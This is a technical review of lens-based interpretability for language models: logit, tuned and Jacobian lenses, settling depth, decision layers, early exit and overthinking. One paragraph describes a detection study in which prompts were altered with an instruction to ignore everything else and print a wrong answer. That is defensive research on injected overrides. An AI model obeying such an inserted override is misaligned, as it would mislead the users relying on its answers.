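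For each token $v$, let $s_v$ be the stimulus and $r_v$ the response, each after subtracting its weighted average over the vocabulary. The weights $w_v$ are the model's original output probabilities, which keeps rare tokens from dominating. The alignment is

$$\frac{\sum_v w_v s_v r_v}{\sqrt{\sum_v w_v s_v^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_v w_v r_v^2}}$$

This amounts to a weighted correlation. The alignment is 1 if the response is twice the stimulus for every token, and −1 if every change has the opposite sign. On Pythia 160M, a small model, alignment rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

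Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to detect unusual inputs. They added an instruction to multiple-choice prompts telling Pythia 12B to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. A detector trained only on prediction trajectories from normal prompts separated the altered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. A simpler baseline, which measures how unusual the hidden state is at a single middle layer, did about as well. The tuned lens clearly beat it only on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and did worse on two other tasks. Converting hidden states into predictions therefore had little benefit for detecting unusual inputs.

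### Forecast or decision?

The main objection to the tuned lens is that its translators are trained to predict what the later layers will do, so an early reading may forecast an answer the model has not yet computed.

Suppose the state at some middle layer represents a banana and a question about colour, but no colour yet. In ordinary text, a state like this usually leads to "yellow", so the translator can learn to map the banana direction to the row for "yellow" in the unembedding. The lens will then show "yellow" when the model has only identified the fruit. If the model later retrieves the colour from the image and answers "blue", the trajectory will look as if the image had overturned an early commitment to the language prior, even though the early "yellow" came from the translator.

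There is evidence that something like this happens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied a tuned lens to the prompt where Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to identify Mars before answering "red". The lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks, if at all. Gurnee and colleagues think the translator detects what kind of word the answer will be and then shows the most likely word of that kind.

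They also tested several lenses on six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate word. The tuned lens predicted the model's output best at every depth, but it recovered the intermediate words less reliably than the logit lens. It recovered almost none on two of the sets, where the reading came from a position with an uninformative next token, such as a full stop. A lens built to predict the next token could hardly have done well there. These results are evidence against using the tuned lens to find intermediate steps, but weaker evidence that its early readings of the answer itself are wrong.

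Restricting the translator to an affine map only partly prevents it from imitating the later layers. The map works on one position at a time, so it cannot get the banana's colour from the image tokens. It also cannot reproduce a rule such as "answer blue if exactly one of these two features is present". But it can store simple associations. If each fruit has its own direction, one matrix can map banana to "yellow" and cherry to "red", and a state with thousands of dimensions has room for thousands of such pairs. Language priors are largely associations of this kind, so the restriction does little to prevent the translator from imitating them, which is the case that matters most here.

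The causal checks don't answer the objection either. They show that the lens relies on features the model uses, and the model does use the banana direction. Erasing that direction would make "yellow" less likely in both the lens's reading and the final output. A forecast based on that direction would therefore pass both tests, and a perfect forecast would have perfect alignment.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant $b_\ell$ from the translators in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, and the difference between the tuned and logit lenses almost vanished. The matrix was close to the identity there, so nearly all the improvement came from adding a vector that is the same for every input, whether the banana is blue or yellow. This rules out an input-specific forecast by the translator in those layers of that model, but not in the middle layers, where "red" appeared too early.

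An early reading from a tuned lens therefore shows that an affine map can predict the answer from the state, but not that the model has already produced the answer. A useful control is to ask the same type of question with a different answer. If the lens still gives "red" at the same early layer when the answer is "blue", it is predicting a typical colour. If it gives the right colour each time, the state contains enough information to identify the answer, and patching can then test whether the output depends on that state.

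### How much information a trajectory keeps

A trajectory for the words "yes" and "no" contains two numbers per layer, but it can reveal a good deal about an image. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object. They trained probes, small classifiers that learn from labelled examples, to recover other facts about the image from the model's internal states and outputs.

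The results for LLaVA-7B on computer-generated scenes of simple objects are typical:

| What the probe receives | Colour of the object asked about (accuracy) | Its material (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state, best layer | 81% | 80% | 0.66 |
| Tuned-lens trajectories, all variants of yes and no | 79% | 74% | 0.86 |
| Tuned-lens trajectories, two tokens | 68% | 63% | 1.19 |
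| Final logits, two tokens | 14% | 52% | 1.78 |
| Final logits, as many numbers as the two-token trajectories | 79% | 71% | 1.17 |
| Baseline | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |

The two-token trajectories keep much of the information about the object in question and less about the rest of the scene. The final logits for the same two tokens keep almost none of this information. But a larger set of final logits, with as many numbers as the trajectories, does about as well or better. So the extra information can be obtained without access to the intermediate layers.

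Most of the loss relative to the full state probably comes from recording so few logits. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the state has dimensions, so if the translator's matrix is invertible, the full set of logits at a layer generally determines the state, except for what the normalisation removes.

Some of the recovered facts were irrelevant to the question. For example, an object's material is recoverable even when the prompt mentions only its colour. A yes/no trajectory can therefore differ between two images because of something that doesn't affect the answer, so a trajectory that changes with the image is not enough to show that the answer is grounded in it. Fedzechkina and colleagues also stress that a probe measures which information is available, not whether the model uses it.

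### Lenses that avoid the forecast

The most prominent newer method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues developed to find concepts that a model could put into words. They call the set of states that a few of these word directions can describe the J-space. A Jacobian is a table of slopes: it gives the change in each output coordinate for a tiny change in each input coordinate. The J-lens averages the Jacobian from the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ to the final state at the same or a later position $t'$, and uses the result in place of a trained matrix:

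$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The average covers 1,000 short texts. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* uses the concept of basketball to explain how the Jacobian differs from a fitted map. When the model is representing basketball, a fitted map estimates what the final layer will contain, including whatever the later layers usually add. The Jacobian measures how the output would change if the basketball direction became very slightly stronger, but not enough to trigger those later computations.

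On the Mars prompt, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". It also recovered intermediate words better than the other two lenses on all six sets of prompts. On prompts with several reasoning steps, erasing its directions changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing the other lenses' directions. But it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, below even the logit lens through most of the network, because it is designed to also count words the model might produce later. The J-lens is therefore unsuitable for measuring when the answer at a given position settles.

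*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that if hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best least-squares fit. For example, suppose the later layers act as a steep switch that turns any positive $x$ into 1 and any negative $x$ into −1. If $x$ has a standard Gaussian distribution, the average slope and the least-squares slope are both about 0.80. But if $x$ is always −1 or 1, the least-squares slope is 1 and the average slope is 0, because a tiny change in $x$ doesn't change the output.

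Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, so the two methods can differ substantially. The switch also shows how the J-lens could miss something the model uses. According to Ostrow and colleagues, the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow through the layers, change little from one token to the next and stay similar across contexts. A feature that the model uses differently in each context may therefore be hard to see. They propose variants that pick out effects that change faster along the text.

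The J-lens is easy to try. According to the review, ten texts work almost as well as 1,000, and Hugging Face's *Jacobian Lens* offers ready-made lenses for specific models.

### Choosing a readout

The logit lens is the first choice for measuring how the model's own answer develops in layers where the lens passes the basic checks, because it has no trained part that could anticipate the answer. In layers where it fails them, a tuned lens is better, ideally with translators trained on text in the same format as the experiment's prompts. The depth a tuned lens gives is the layer from which an affine map can predict the answer, which is enough for early exit.

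A trained probe is the right tool for testing whether a state contains a particular fact, such as the colour of an object in the image, even if the model is not about to output it. The probe needs labelled examples, and the test set should contain unfamiliar pairings of object and colour. Otherwise, a probe trained on ordinary photographs can score well by learning the usual colours of objects, such as yellow for bananas.

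When both lenses are readable, reporting the settling depth from each is useful. If the tuned lens settles ten layers before the logit lens, the answer in those ten layers may be only a forecast, so those are the layers to test by patching.

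## Turning a trajectory into a settling depth

A lens gives one prediction per layer. To compare two questions or two models, researchers usually reduce that series to a single layer number, in at least half a dozen ways. The terms "saturation layer", "prediction depth" and "settling depth" do not always refer to the same calculation, so a reported depth is hard to interpret without its formula.

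### One trajectory, several depths

Suppose a model with eight layers answers "blue" to the question about the recoloured banana, and the logit lens gives these (invented) readings at the answer position:

| Layer | Top word | Margin, blue minus yellow | Probability of blue against yellow | Divergence from the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | −3 | 5% | 0.80 |
| 2 | the | −2 | 12% | 0.66 |
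| 3 | yellow | −1 | 27% | 0.47 |
| 4 | blue | 0.2 | 55% | 0.22 |
| 5 | yellow | −0.5 | 38% | 0.36 |
| 6 | blue | 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 7 | blue | 3 | 95% | 0.01 |
| 8 | blue | 4 | 98% | 0 |

The last two columns ignore every word except the two colours. With a margin of $m$, the two-way probability of "blue" is $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

Write $t_\ell$ for the top word at layer $\ell$ and $L$ for the last layer. The simplest measure is the first layer at which the final answer ranks first:

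$$\ell_{\text{first}} = \min\{\ell : t_\ell = t_L\}$$

This is layer 4. But "yellow" returns at layer 5, so the answer hasn't settled yet. The settling depth is the first layer of the unbroken run that lasts to the end:

$$\ell_{\text{settle}} = \min\{\ell : t_k = t_L \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\}$$

This is layer 6. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, call it the saturation layer, and Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, calls it the settling layer. Hu gives every token a settling layer, even if the answer arrives only at the last layer. Lioubashevski and colleagues don't count an answer that arrives at the last layer as saturated, and they analyse only tokens that saturate within the first 85% of the layers. That suits their study of what happens after saturation, but an average depth over such a sample would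 be too low.

The margin rises most steeply from layer 6 to layer 7, where it grows by 2. A 90% threshold on the two-way probability also gives layer 7, because it requires a margin of at least $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. A 70% threshold would give layer 6.

The same run can correctly be assigned a depth of 4, 6 or 7, depending on the measure. The first appearance is the earliest layer at which stopping would have given the model's final answer. The settling depth is the layer after which stopping would always have given that answer. The steepest rise shows where the layers contributed most to the margin, and the threshold shows where the preference became strong. The first three can't be used directly as rules for stopping early because they require the complete run.

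Small changes in the readings can also move the settling depth. In the example, "yellow" leads by only half a logit at layer 5, and a slightly different reading there would have moved the settling depth from 6 to 4. A near-tie at layer 7 could have moved it to 8. The first appearance is therefore worth reporting too, because a large gap between it and the settling depth shows that the top word switched back and forth. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, made this check for tuned-lens readings. They recorded the first layer at which a token's rank crossed a threshold, repeated the analysis with the last crossing, and found qualitatively similar results.

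### Measures that use the whole distribution

The top word can stay the same while the probabilities behind it change a good deal. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, therefore compare each layer's full distribution $q$ with the final distribution $p$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p) - \tfrac12 H(q)$$

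$H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Measured in bits, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Unlike the KL divergence, it doesn't depend on the order of the two distributions. Chen and colleagues define the settling depth as the first layer where the divergence is at most 0.5.

In the banana example that is layer 3, where the top word is still "yellow". (The figures in the table cover only two words and would differ over a full vocabulary.) A threshold of 0.25 gives layer 4. The divergence climbs back to 0.36 at layer 5, but this doesn't change the result, because Chen and colleagues apply the threshold to the lowest divergence so far. They describe this as a strict notion of settling, but recording the first crossing is more lenient than requiring the divergence to stay below 0.25, which would give layer 6.

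The threshold also affected their findings. They computed the share of generated tokens that settle in roughly the last 15% of layers and correlated it with accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. At a threshold of 0.5, the correlation averaged 0.687 over 32 combinations of model and benchmark. When they varied the threshold for one model on the science questions, 0.25 gave a flatter relationship than 0.5 or 0.75. The correlations look stronger than they are because each is computed from the averages of only five groups of responses, which removes most of the variation between responses.

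Top-K mass is another way to use more than the top word. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, who use it to compare true with hallucinated words in image captions, take the set $S_K$ of the $K$ tokens that rank highest at the final layer. They then add up the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to those tokens:

$$M_K(\ell) = \sum_{w \in S_K} p_\ell(w), \qquad \bar M_K = \frac1L \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} M_K(\ell)$$

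$M_K(\ell)$ measures how far a layer has narrowed the vocabulary to the final candidates, but not which candidate leads. If the final top two are "blue" and "yellow", a layer that gives "yellow" 60% and "blue" 10% has an $M_2$ of 70%, and so does a layer with the two figures swapped. Fazli and colleagues plot their histograms with $K = 40$, and both colours would almost certainly be among the top 40 words for a banana. Top-K mass is therefore unsuited to finding the layer where the colour in the image overtakes the banana's usual colour.

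Another problem is that the average $\bar M_K$ mixes depth with final confidence. Suppose two words both jump from zero to their final top-K mass at layer 5 of 8 and stay there. If the final mass is 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other, the averages are 0.45 and 0.25, even though both words settle at the same layer. Dividing each curve by its value at the last layer removes this difference.

### Prediction depth and the order of learning

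The term "prediction depth" comes from image classification. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) wanted to know how many layers a network needs to classify a given picture. Their networks had no residual stream that an output matrix could read at every layer, so they used nearest neighbours. After each of a series of layers, they found the 30 training images whose hidden states were closest to the picture's and took the most common class among them. The prediction depth is the first layer from which this vote matches the network's final answer at every layer onward. It is 0 if the votes match from the raw input onward.

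This is the settling depth with a different readout. A nearest-neighbour readout works with answers in any format, because it depends only on which images lie close together. However, it requires many labelled examples of every possible answer, which is feasible for ten or a hundred classes but hardly feasible for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

The measure passed some sensible checks. Mislabelled and visually confusing pictures tended to have a large depth, and different networks gave correlated depths for the same pictures. On average, predictions with a small depth were more likely to be correct. But some pictures outside the training set had a small depth and were nearly always misclassified. For example, the network classified birds in flight against a blue sky as aeroplanes. When the prediction depth was small, differently trained copies of the network usually predicted the same class,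 whether or not it was right.

Baldock and colleagues also compared prediction depth with the iteration learned, which is the training step from which the network's prediction for a picture no longer changes. The two definitions have the same form, except that one counts layers and the other counts training steps. In all four datasets they studied, pictures with a small prediction depth tended to be learned early.

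Belrose and colleagues repeated the comparison on a language model, replacing the nearest neighbours with lenses. They used Pythia 12B, for which 143 evenly spaced training checkpoints are available, and computed the Spearman correlation between prediction depth and iteration learned on each of eleven tasks:

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| PiQA (everyday physics) | 0.660 | 0.620 |
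| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 0.555 | 0.292 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 0.547 | 0.485 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.530 | 0.505 |
| WinoGrande (whom or what a sentence refers to) | 0.517 | 0.537 |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 0.498 | 0.277 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.409 | −0.099 |
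| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.395 | 0.435 |
| RTE (the same, on a smaller dataset) | 0.156 | 0.347 |

The tuned lens gives the higher correlation on eight of the eleven tasks and a positive correlation on all eleven. On QQP, the two lenses lead to opposite conclusions, even though the model, questions and final answers are the same in both columns. Questions that the model learned late settle later according to the tuned lens but earlier according to the logit lens.

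Belrose and colleagues take the correlation as support for using prediction depth to measure difficulty. This is reasonable, but "learned" here means only that the prediction stopped changing, and Pythia 12B scored not far above chance on several of these tasks, including 53% on the two-way QNLI and 40% on the three-way MNLI. If a model mostly gives one default label, its predictions for the items that get that label could settle early in training and at an early layer without those items being easy.

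### Choices that change the number

Default labels are also a problem when researchers compare only the listed options. If a question offers "yes" and "no" and the experimenter ranks only these two words, one of them leads at every layer, even where both rank in the thousands in the full vocabulary. When the early readings are pure noise, the final answer will sometimes lead by luck just before it really settles. With $n$ options, this makes the measured depth too early by $1/(n-1)$ layers on average, which is one layer for two options and a third of a layer for four.

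A steady preference for one answer distorts settling depths much more. Gupta and colleagues found that on film reviews, Pythia 6.9B on average favoured "positive" over "negative" until the last layer. By this measure, a review that the model finally calls positive may seem to settle at the very beginning, and one that it finally calls negative may seem to settle at the very end. It is therefore safest to compare depths between items with the same final answer.

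Ranking against the full vocabulary avoids this kind of spurious early settling. It also gives two depths for a multiple-choice question, one at which the model finds the valid options and one at which it chooses between them. Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options rose to the top ranks during the first half of the model and that the choice between them came later. They confirmed this without a lens by copying the state at the answer position from a film-review prompt into a multiple-choice prompt. When they copied it in an early layer, the model still produced a letter from A to D, but when they copied it in a late layer, the model produced "positive" or "negative". The switch happened close to the layer where the tuned lens first showed only valid options at the top.

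An answer can appear to settle later than it does if its probability is split across several spellings. If a layer gives "yellow" 30%, "blue" 20% and "Blue" 15%, the top token is "yellow", although blue has 35% in total. The experimenter therefore has to add up the probabilities of each answer's spellings before ranking the answers, exponentiating first if the data are logits.

When an answer has several tokens, each token has its own settling depth. For prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", Gupta and colleagues tracked each token of answers like "New York City" separately. The first token reached the top ranks much later in the network than the second and third, as expected, since "New York" makes "City" easy to guess. Averaging over the three tokens would therefore make long answers look shallower than short ones. It is better to report the depth of the token that distinguishes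 the competing answers. If the alternatives are "New York" and "New Orleans", that is the second token.

To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers scale the settling depth by the number of layers, but their formulas differ. Hu numbers the layers from 0 and divides by $L-1$, so the first layer gets 0 and the last gets 1. In the banana example, settling at the sixth layer gives 5/7, or 0.71. Numbering from 1 and dividing by $L$ gives 6/8, or 0.75. The difference shrinks in deeper models, but it could still affect a claim about a few percentage points of depth. Two models may also be at different stages of processing at the same relative depth.

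Finally, an average can hide how settling depths are distributed. If half the questions settle at layer 3 and half at layer 7, the mean is 5, although no question settles there. Hu measured the settling layer of each generated token in six open models. The share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. In five of the six models the mean was lower than the median, because a minority of tokens settled very early. The models generated different texts, so comparisons between them need some care. In one long run the Llama model fell into a loop and used only 45 distinct tokens out of 2,048. Repetitive text is easy to predict, which may explain part of that model's early settling.

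### Is there a layer at which models decide?

The strongest claim for a single depth comes from Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*. They applied the logit lens to four instruction-tuned models on four multiple-choice datasets, with 100 questions per dataset and four options per question. At each layer they ranked the letters A to D and computed $\bar r_\ell$, the average rank of the letter that the model finally chose. The Hard Decision Layer is the layer with the largest improvement:

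$$\ell_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_\ell\,\big(\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_\ell\big)$$

The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would select the largest deterioration, but its text makes the intended order clear. Unlike the settling depth, this measure gives one number for a whole dataset. It can be useless for a single question. In the banana example, "blue" moves from second to first among the two colours at layer 4 and again at layer 6, so the two layers tie.

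The results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, were these:

| Model | Hard Decision Layer | Accuracy before the jump | After the jump | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that each model's answer settles at a fixed layer, and that this layer is a natural property of the architecture. As evidence, they report that the layer stayed the same with three, four or five answer options and, with one exception, after fine-tuning.

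Every sequence of average ranks has a largest step, so finding such a layer in every model is not evidence for this conclusion. The size of the step and the consistency of its position are more informative. In Qwen on CommonsenseQA, the average rank fell from 2.42 to 1.01 in one step, which means that nearly all the questions changed at the same layer. In Llama on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, it fell only from 2.72 to 1.97, so the final answer was typically still in second place at that layer. The largest step came at the model's usual layer in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions were on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, where the layer was 23 instead of 18 for Llama and 33 instead of 32 for Granite. Llama's final accuracy there was 0.32, close to guessing, and fine-tuning moved its layer back to 18. With 100 questions, the layer 23 result may well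 be noise.

The jump is thus real and fairly regular, at least in Qwen, but it may not mark a decision. The logit lens would show accuracy near 25% before the jump if the model had not yet chosen an option. It would show the same accuracy if the model had chosen but stored the choice in a form that the output matrix can't decode, like the rotated state in the three-word toy model. In that case, the jump would mark the layer where the answer becomes readable.

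The study's experiment with labels suggests that format accounts for some of the jump. On QASC, a set of school science questions, Qwen's final accuracy was at least as high with Roman numerals (0.77) as with letters (0.72). But just after the jump, its accuracy was 0.57 with Roman numerals and 0.70 with letters, so the later layers added 20 points for Roman numerals and 2 for letters. If layer 25 were simply where the model picks an option, the label style should have made much less difference.

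Other experiments tested whether the model's choice can be detected before the lens makes it readable. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, patched the state at the last position between two versions of a question that differed in which letter was correct. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching the output of layer 24 was enough to change the answer to the other letter. The largest increases in the letter's score under the logit lens came later, at layers 26 and 29. This suggests that the state determines the answer a few layers before the lens shows it.

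They also replaced the labels A, B, C and D with random letters such as Q, Z, R and X. Olmo and a small Qwen model sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D first and switched to the letters in the prompt only in late layers. Someone who ranks only the four letters in the prompt would not see this.

The choice may even happen at a different position. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B to identify the winning option. The probes succeeded in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, which comes before the word "Answer". At the answer position, they succeeded only in later layers. To see what the probes had detected, Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels without moving the options, so the second option might now be labelled D. At the line break, the probes still identified the winning option's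 place in the list but not its new letter. Near the answer position, they identified the new letter but not the place in the list. The models apparently select an option first and look up its letter later.

A probe shows only that the information is present, and the layer numbers from patching are for Olmo, which the Hard Decision Layer study did not test. Still, the experiments fit together well. The jump most likely marks the layer where the letter of an already selected option reaches the answer position in a form the lens can read. That would explain why the jump occurs at the same layer for easy and difficult questions, which would be odd if the model worked out the answer there. It also means that layer 25 in Qwen can't be treated as the point of decision without patching earlier layers and positions.

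### What happens after the top word settles

The lower-ranked words can still change above the settling depth. Lioubashevski and colleagues extended the saturation layer to these words, defining the $k$-th saturation layer as the one from which the word in place $k$ no longer changes. In one example from GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, "toy" settled in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second place at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third place at layer 46.

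Over 60,000 tokens of news text, the top five places tended to settle in this order. The same was true of a vision transformer that classifies images and, for the first three places, of the speech recogniser Whisper. Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through a series of separate tasks, first determining the top word, then the second, and so on. Given a hidden state from GPT2-XL, a simple classifier identified which of five such tasks the model was performing with 91% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

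However, the order also appeared in a GPT2-XL with random weights, which has not learned any tasks. Lioubashevski and colleagues infer that the order is inherent in the architecture. A simpler explanation is that the order mostly follows from how rankings work. When the top two words swap places, second place changes too, so second place can rarely settle before first. In addition, the highest of many random scores are usually further apart than those lower down. If the scores come from a bell curve, the gap between first and second is on average about twice the gap between second and third, and three times the gap between third and fourth. Small changes from layer to layer will therefore keep reshuffling the lower places after the top one has settled.

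They also ran an intervention on pairs of positions in the same text where the model predicted the same word but settled on it at different depths. They copied a state from the early-settling position into the run for the late-settling one. The prediction usually settled at once if the copied state came from the saturation layer or above, and almost never did if it came from below. This result is less decisive than it looks, because a state from the saturation layer already ranks the word first by definition, while a state from the layer just below does not. The experiment does show that the later layers usually leave the inserted word in place, but this can be explained without a signal that switches the model to the next task.

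In the banana example, "yellow" may still move between second and tenth place after "blue" has settled in first, which changes the margin between them. Two photographs with the same settling depth can therefore end with very different margins, so a study of how strongly the image outweighs the prior has to follow the margin up to the last layer.

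## Stopping at a layer and scoring the answer: early-exit analysis

Early-exit analysis compares each layer's answer with the correct answer. Settling depth compares it with the model's own final answer, so it doesn't distinguish a model that settles on a wrong answer from one that settles on the right one. Aravindan and Kejriwal's results for Qwen3-4B show how widely the two measures can differ. On all four of their datasets, the option the model finally chose reached an average rank below 1.1 at layer 25, so the answers had settled about equally well. But accuracy at that layer ranged from 87% on everyday reasoning questions to 40% on graduate-level ones.

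### The accuracy curve

The analysis requires questions with known answers. The experimenter runs the model once per question, applies a lens to the state at the answer position after every layer, and takes the highest-scoring option as that layer's answer $\hat y_\ell$. With $N$ questions and correct answers $y_i$, the accuracy at layer $\ell$ is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_\ell = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_\ell(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

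where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Plotting this against the layer number gives the accuracy curve. Its last point is the model's ordinary accuracy.

A rise or fall in the curve is a net figure. If the layers after $\ell$ turn $c$ wrong answers into right ones and $d$ right answers into wrong ones, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_L - \mathrm{Acc}_\ell = \frac{c-d}{N}$$

If accuracy on 100 questions rises from 60% to 70%, the later layers may have corrected ten answers and spoiled none, or corrected 25 and spoiled 15. The counts $c$ and $d$ are therefore worth reporting separately, and they also help readers judge whether a change is real. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's data, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 100 graduate-level questions fell from 41% to 32% between its largest jump and the final layer. Nine spoiled answers and no corrected ones would be good evidence that the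 later layers did harm, but 25 spoiled and 16 corrected could easily be chance.

A model's general preference for one label can lower a layer's accuracy even when the layer separates the classes well. Many studies therefore use calibrated accuracy. With two balanced classes, the experimenter counts an answer as correct if the right label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset. If a layer gives "positive" a median probability of 80%, a film review with 85% counts as positive and one with 75% as negative. This shows whether the layer separates the two classes, but it overstates how accurate the model would be if it exited there, because a system that stopped at that layer and took the top label would call both reviews positive.

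### Why trained exits measure a different model

The methods described so far leave the model unchanged. Engineers who build early-exit systems often attach trained output networks to some layers, or continue training the whole model so that its middle layers produce usable predictions. An accuracy curve from such a system describes the system after training, so a middle layer may answer well because of the extra training even if the same layer of the original model stored the answer in another form or had not computed it yet. Belrose and colleagues therefore rule out using procedures that modify the training process to analyse existing models.

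Engineers have a reason to train models for early exit, because unmodified models often have few layers that can be skipped. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* tested an idealised rule that stops once a layer's logits are similar enough to the final ones, which can be checked only by running the whole model. When accuracy was allowed to fall by up to five points, Llama2-7B skipped an average of 4.7% of its layers on the exam questions of MMLU, and Llama3-8B skipped only 0.2%. The more recent gpt-oss-20B skipped 7.3%, so the decline is not uniform. Because the rule depends on agreement with the final output, it can't identify layers that answer more accurately than the final one.

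### Overthinking: when the last layers make the answer worse

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found such layers in *Overthinking the Truth*, using few-shot prompts, which show the model solved examples, called demonstrations, before the question. In half of the prompts, they shifted all the labels consistently, so that every sports story in a set of news articles might be labelled "Business" and every business story "Science". They tested eleven models on fourteen classification datasets, with up to 40 demonstrations per prompt.

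With 40 wrongly labelled demonstrations, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 points less accurate than with correct ones. Random labels lowered its accuracy by only 15 points. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J's tendency to choose the shifted label had doubled by 40 demonstrations, so it was following the wrong pattern rather than just making random errors.

Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to plot calibrated accuracy by layer. The curves for correct and wrong demonstrations were similar in the early layers but diverged sharply at what they call a critical layer. After that layer, accuracy kept rising with correct demonstrations but fell with wrong ones, a decline they call overthinking. In GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

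To find out which part of the late layers was responsible, they removed the late layers altogether, then only the attention in them, then only the MLPs. These are the average accuracies with wrong demonstrations:

| Model | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (cut after layer 16) | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT2-XL (after layer 30) | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
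| GPT-NeoX (after layer 32) | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, removing attention from the late layers recovered almost all of the ten points, while removing the late MLPs had almost no effect. With correct demonstrations, stopping after layer 16 lowered the score by only 1.5 points. The effect is much smaller in GPT2-XL, and in GPT-NeoX it is within the standard error of about 1.5 points.

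The results for the other models are also mixed. Llama2-7B did better at layer 19 than at its final layer on all fourteen datasets. But for four of the models, the best early exit that Halawi and colleagues report beats the final layer on 11 of 16 datasets (including two toy tasks), which would happen by chance about one time in ten. The exit layer also differs from model to model, and if they picked it from the same curves, a chance result is even more likely. Overthinking is well established in some models, and its strength varies a good deal.

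### Tracing the loss to a few attention heads

Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which look up information separately. Halawi and colleagues suspected heads that find earlier demonstrations of the same class and copy their labels. In a toy task with wrong labels, the model has to classify "beet" after seeing "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" all labelled "sport". A head of the suspected kind attends to those three labels and promotes "sport". They scored each head by

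$$\mathrm{PM} = A_{\text{same}} - \frac{A_{\text{other}}}{K-1}$$

where $A_{\text{same}}$ is its total attention to the labels of demonstrations from the same class as the question, $A_{\text{other}}$ is its attention to all other demonstrations' labels, and $K$ is the number of classes. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a balanced set of demonstrations scores about zero. High scores began to appear around the critical layers.

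They then switched off the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. On average, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations, and lowered accuracy with correct demonstrations by 1.3 points. Switching off five random heads barely helped. The experiment is convincing because they chose the heads using only the toy task and tested the effect of removing them on fourteen other datasets. But more than half of the gap remained, perhaps because other components contribute or because setting a head's output to zero does some damage of its own.

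Whether the late change counts as a corruption also depends on the answer key. A user who labels forty sports stories "Business" may have made a mistake or may want the model to use the label that way. If the user wants this, the late heads are following the prompt, and the same curve would show a correction. Halawi and colleagues also replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" for film reviews. With wrong demonstrations, the early layers then scored no better than chance. They had scored above chance with the original labels, apparently because they used the words' ordinary meaning rather than the pattern in the demonstrations. So an early exit helps here because the ordinary meaning happens to match the key, and it would not help if the prompt had deliberately redefined the labels.

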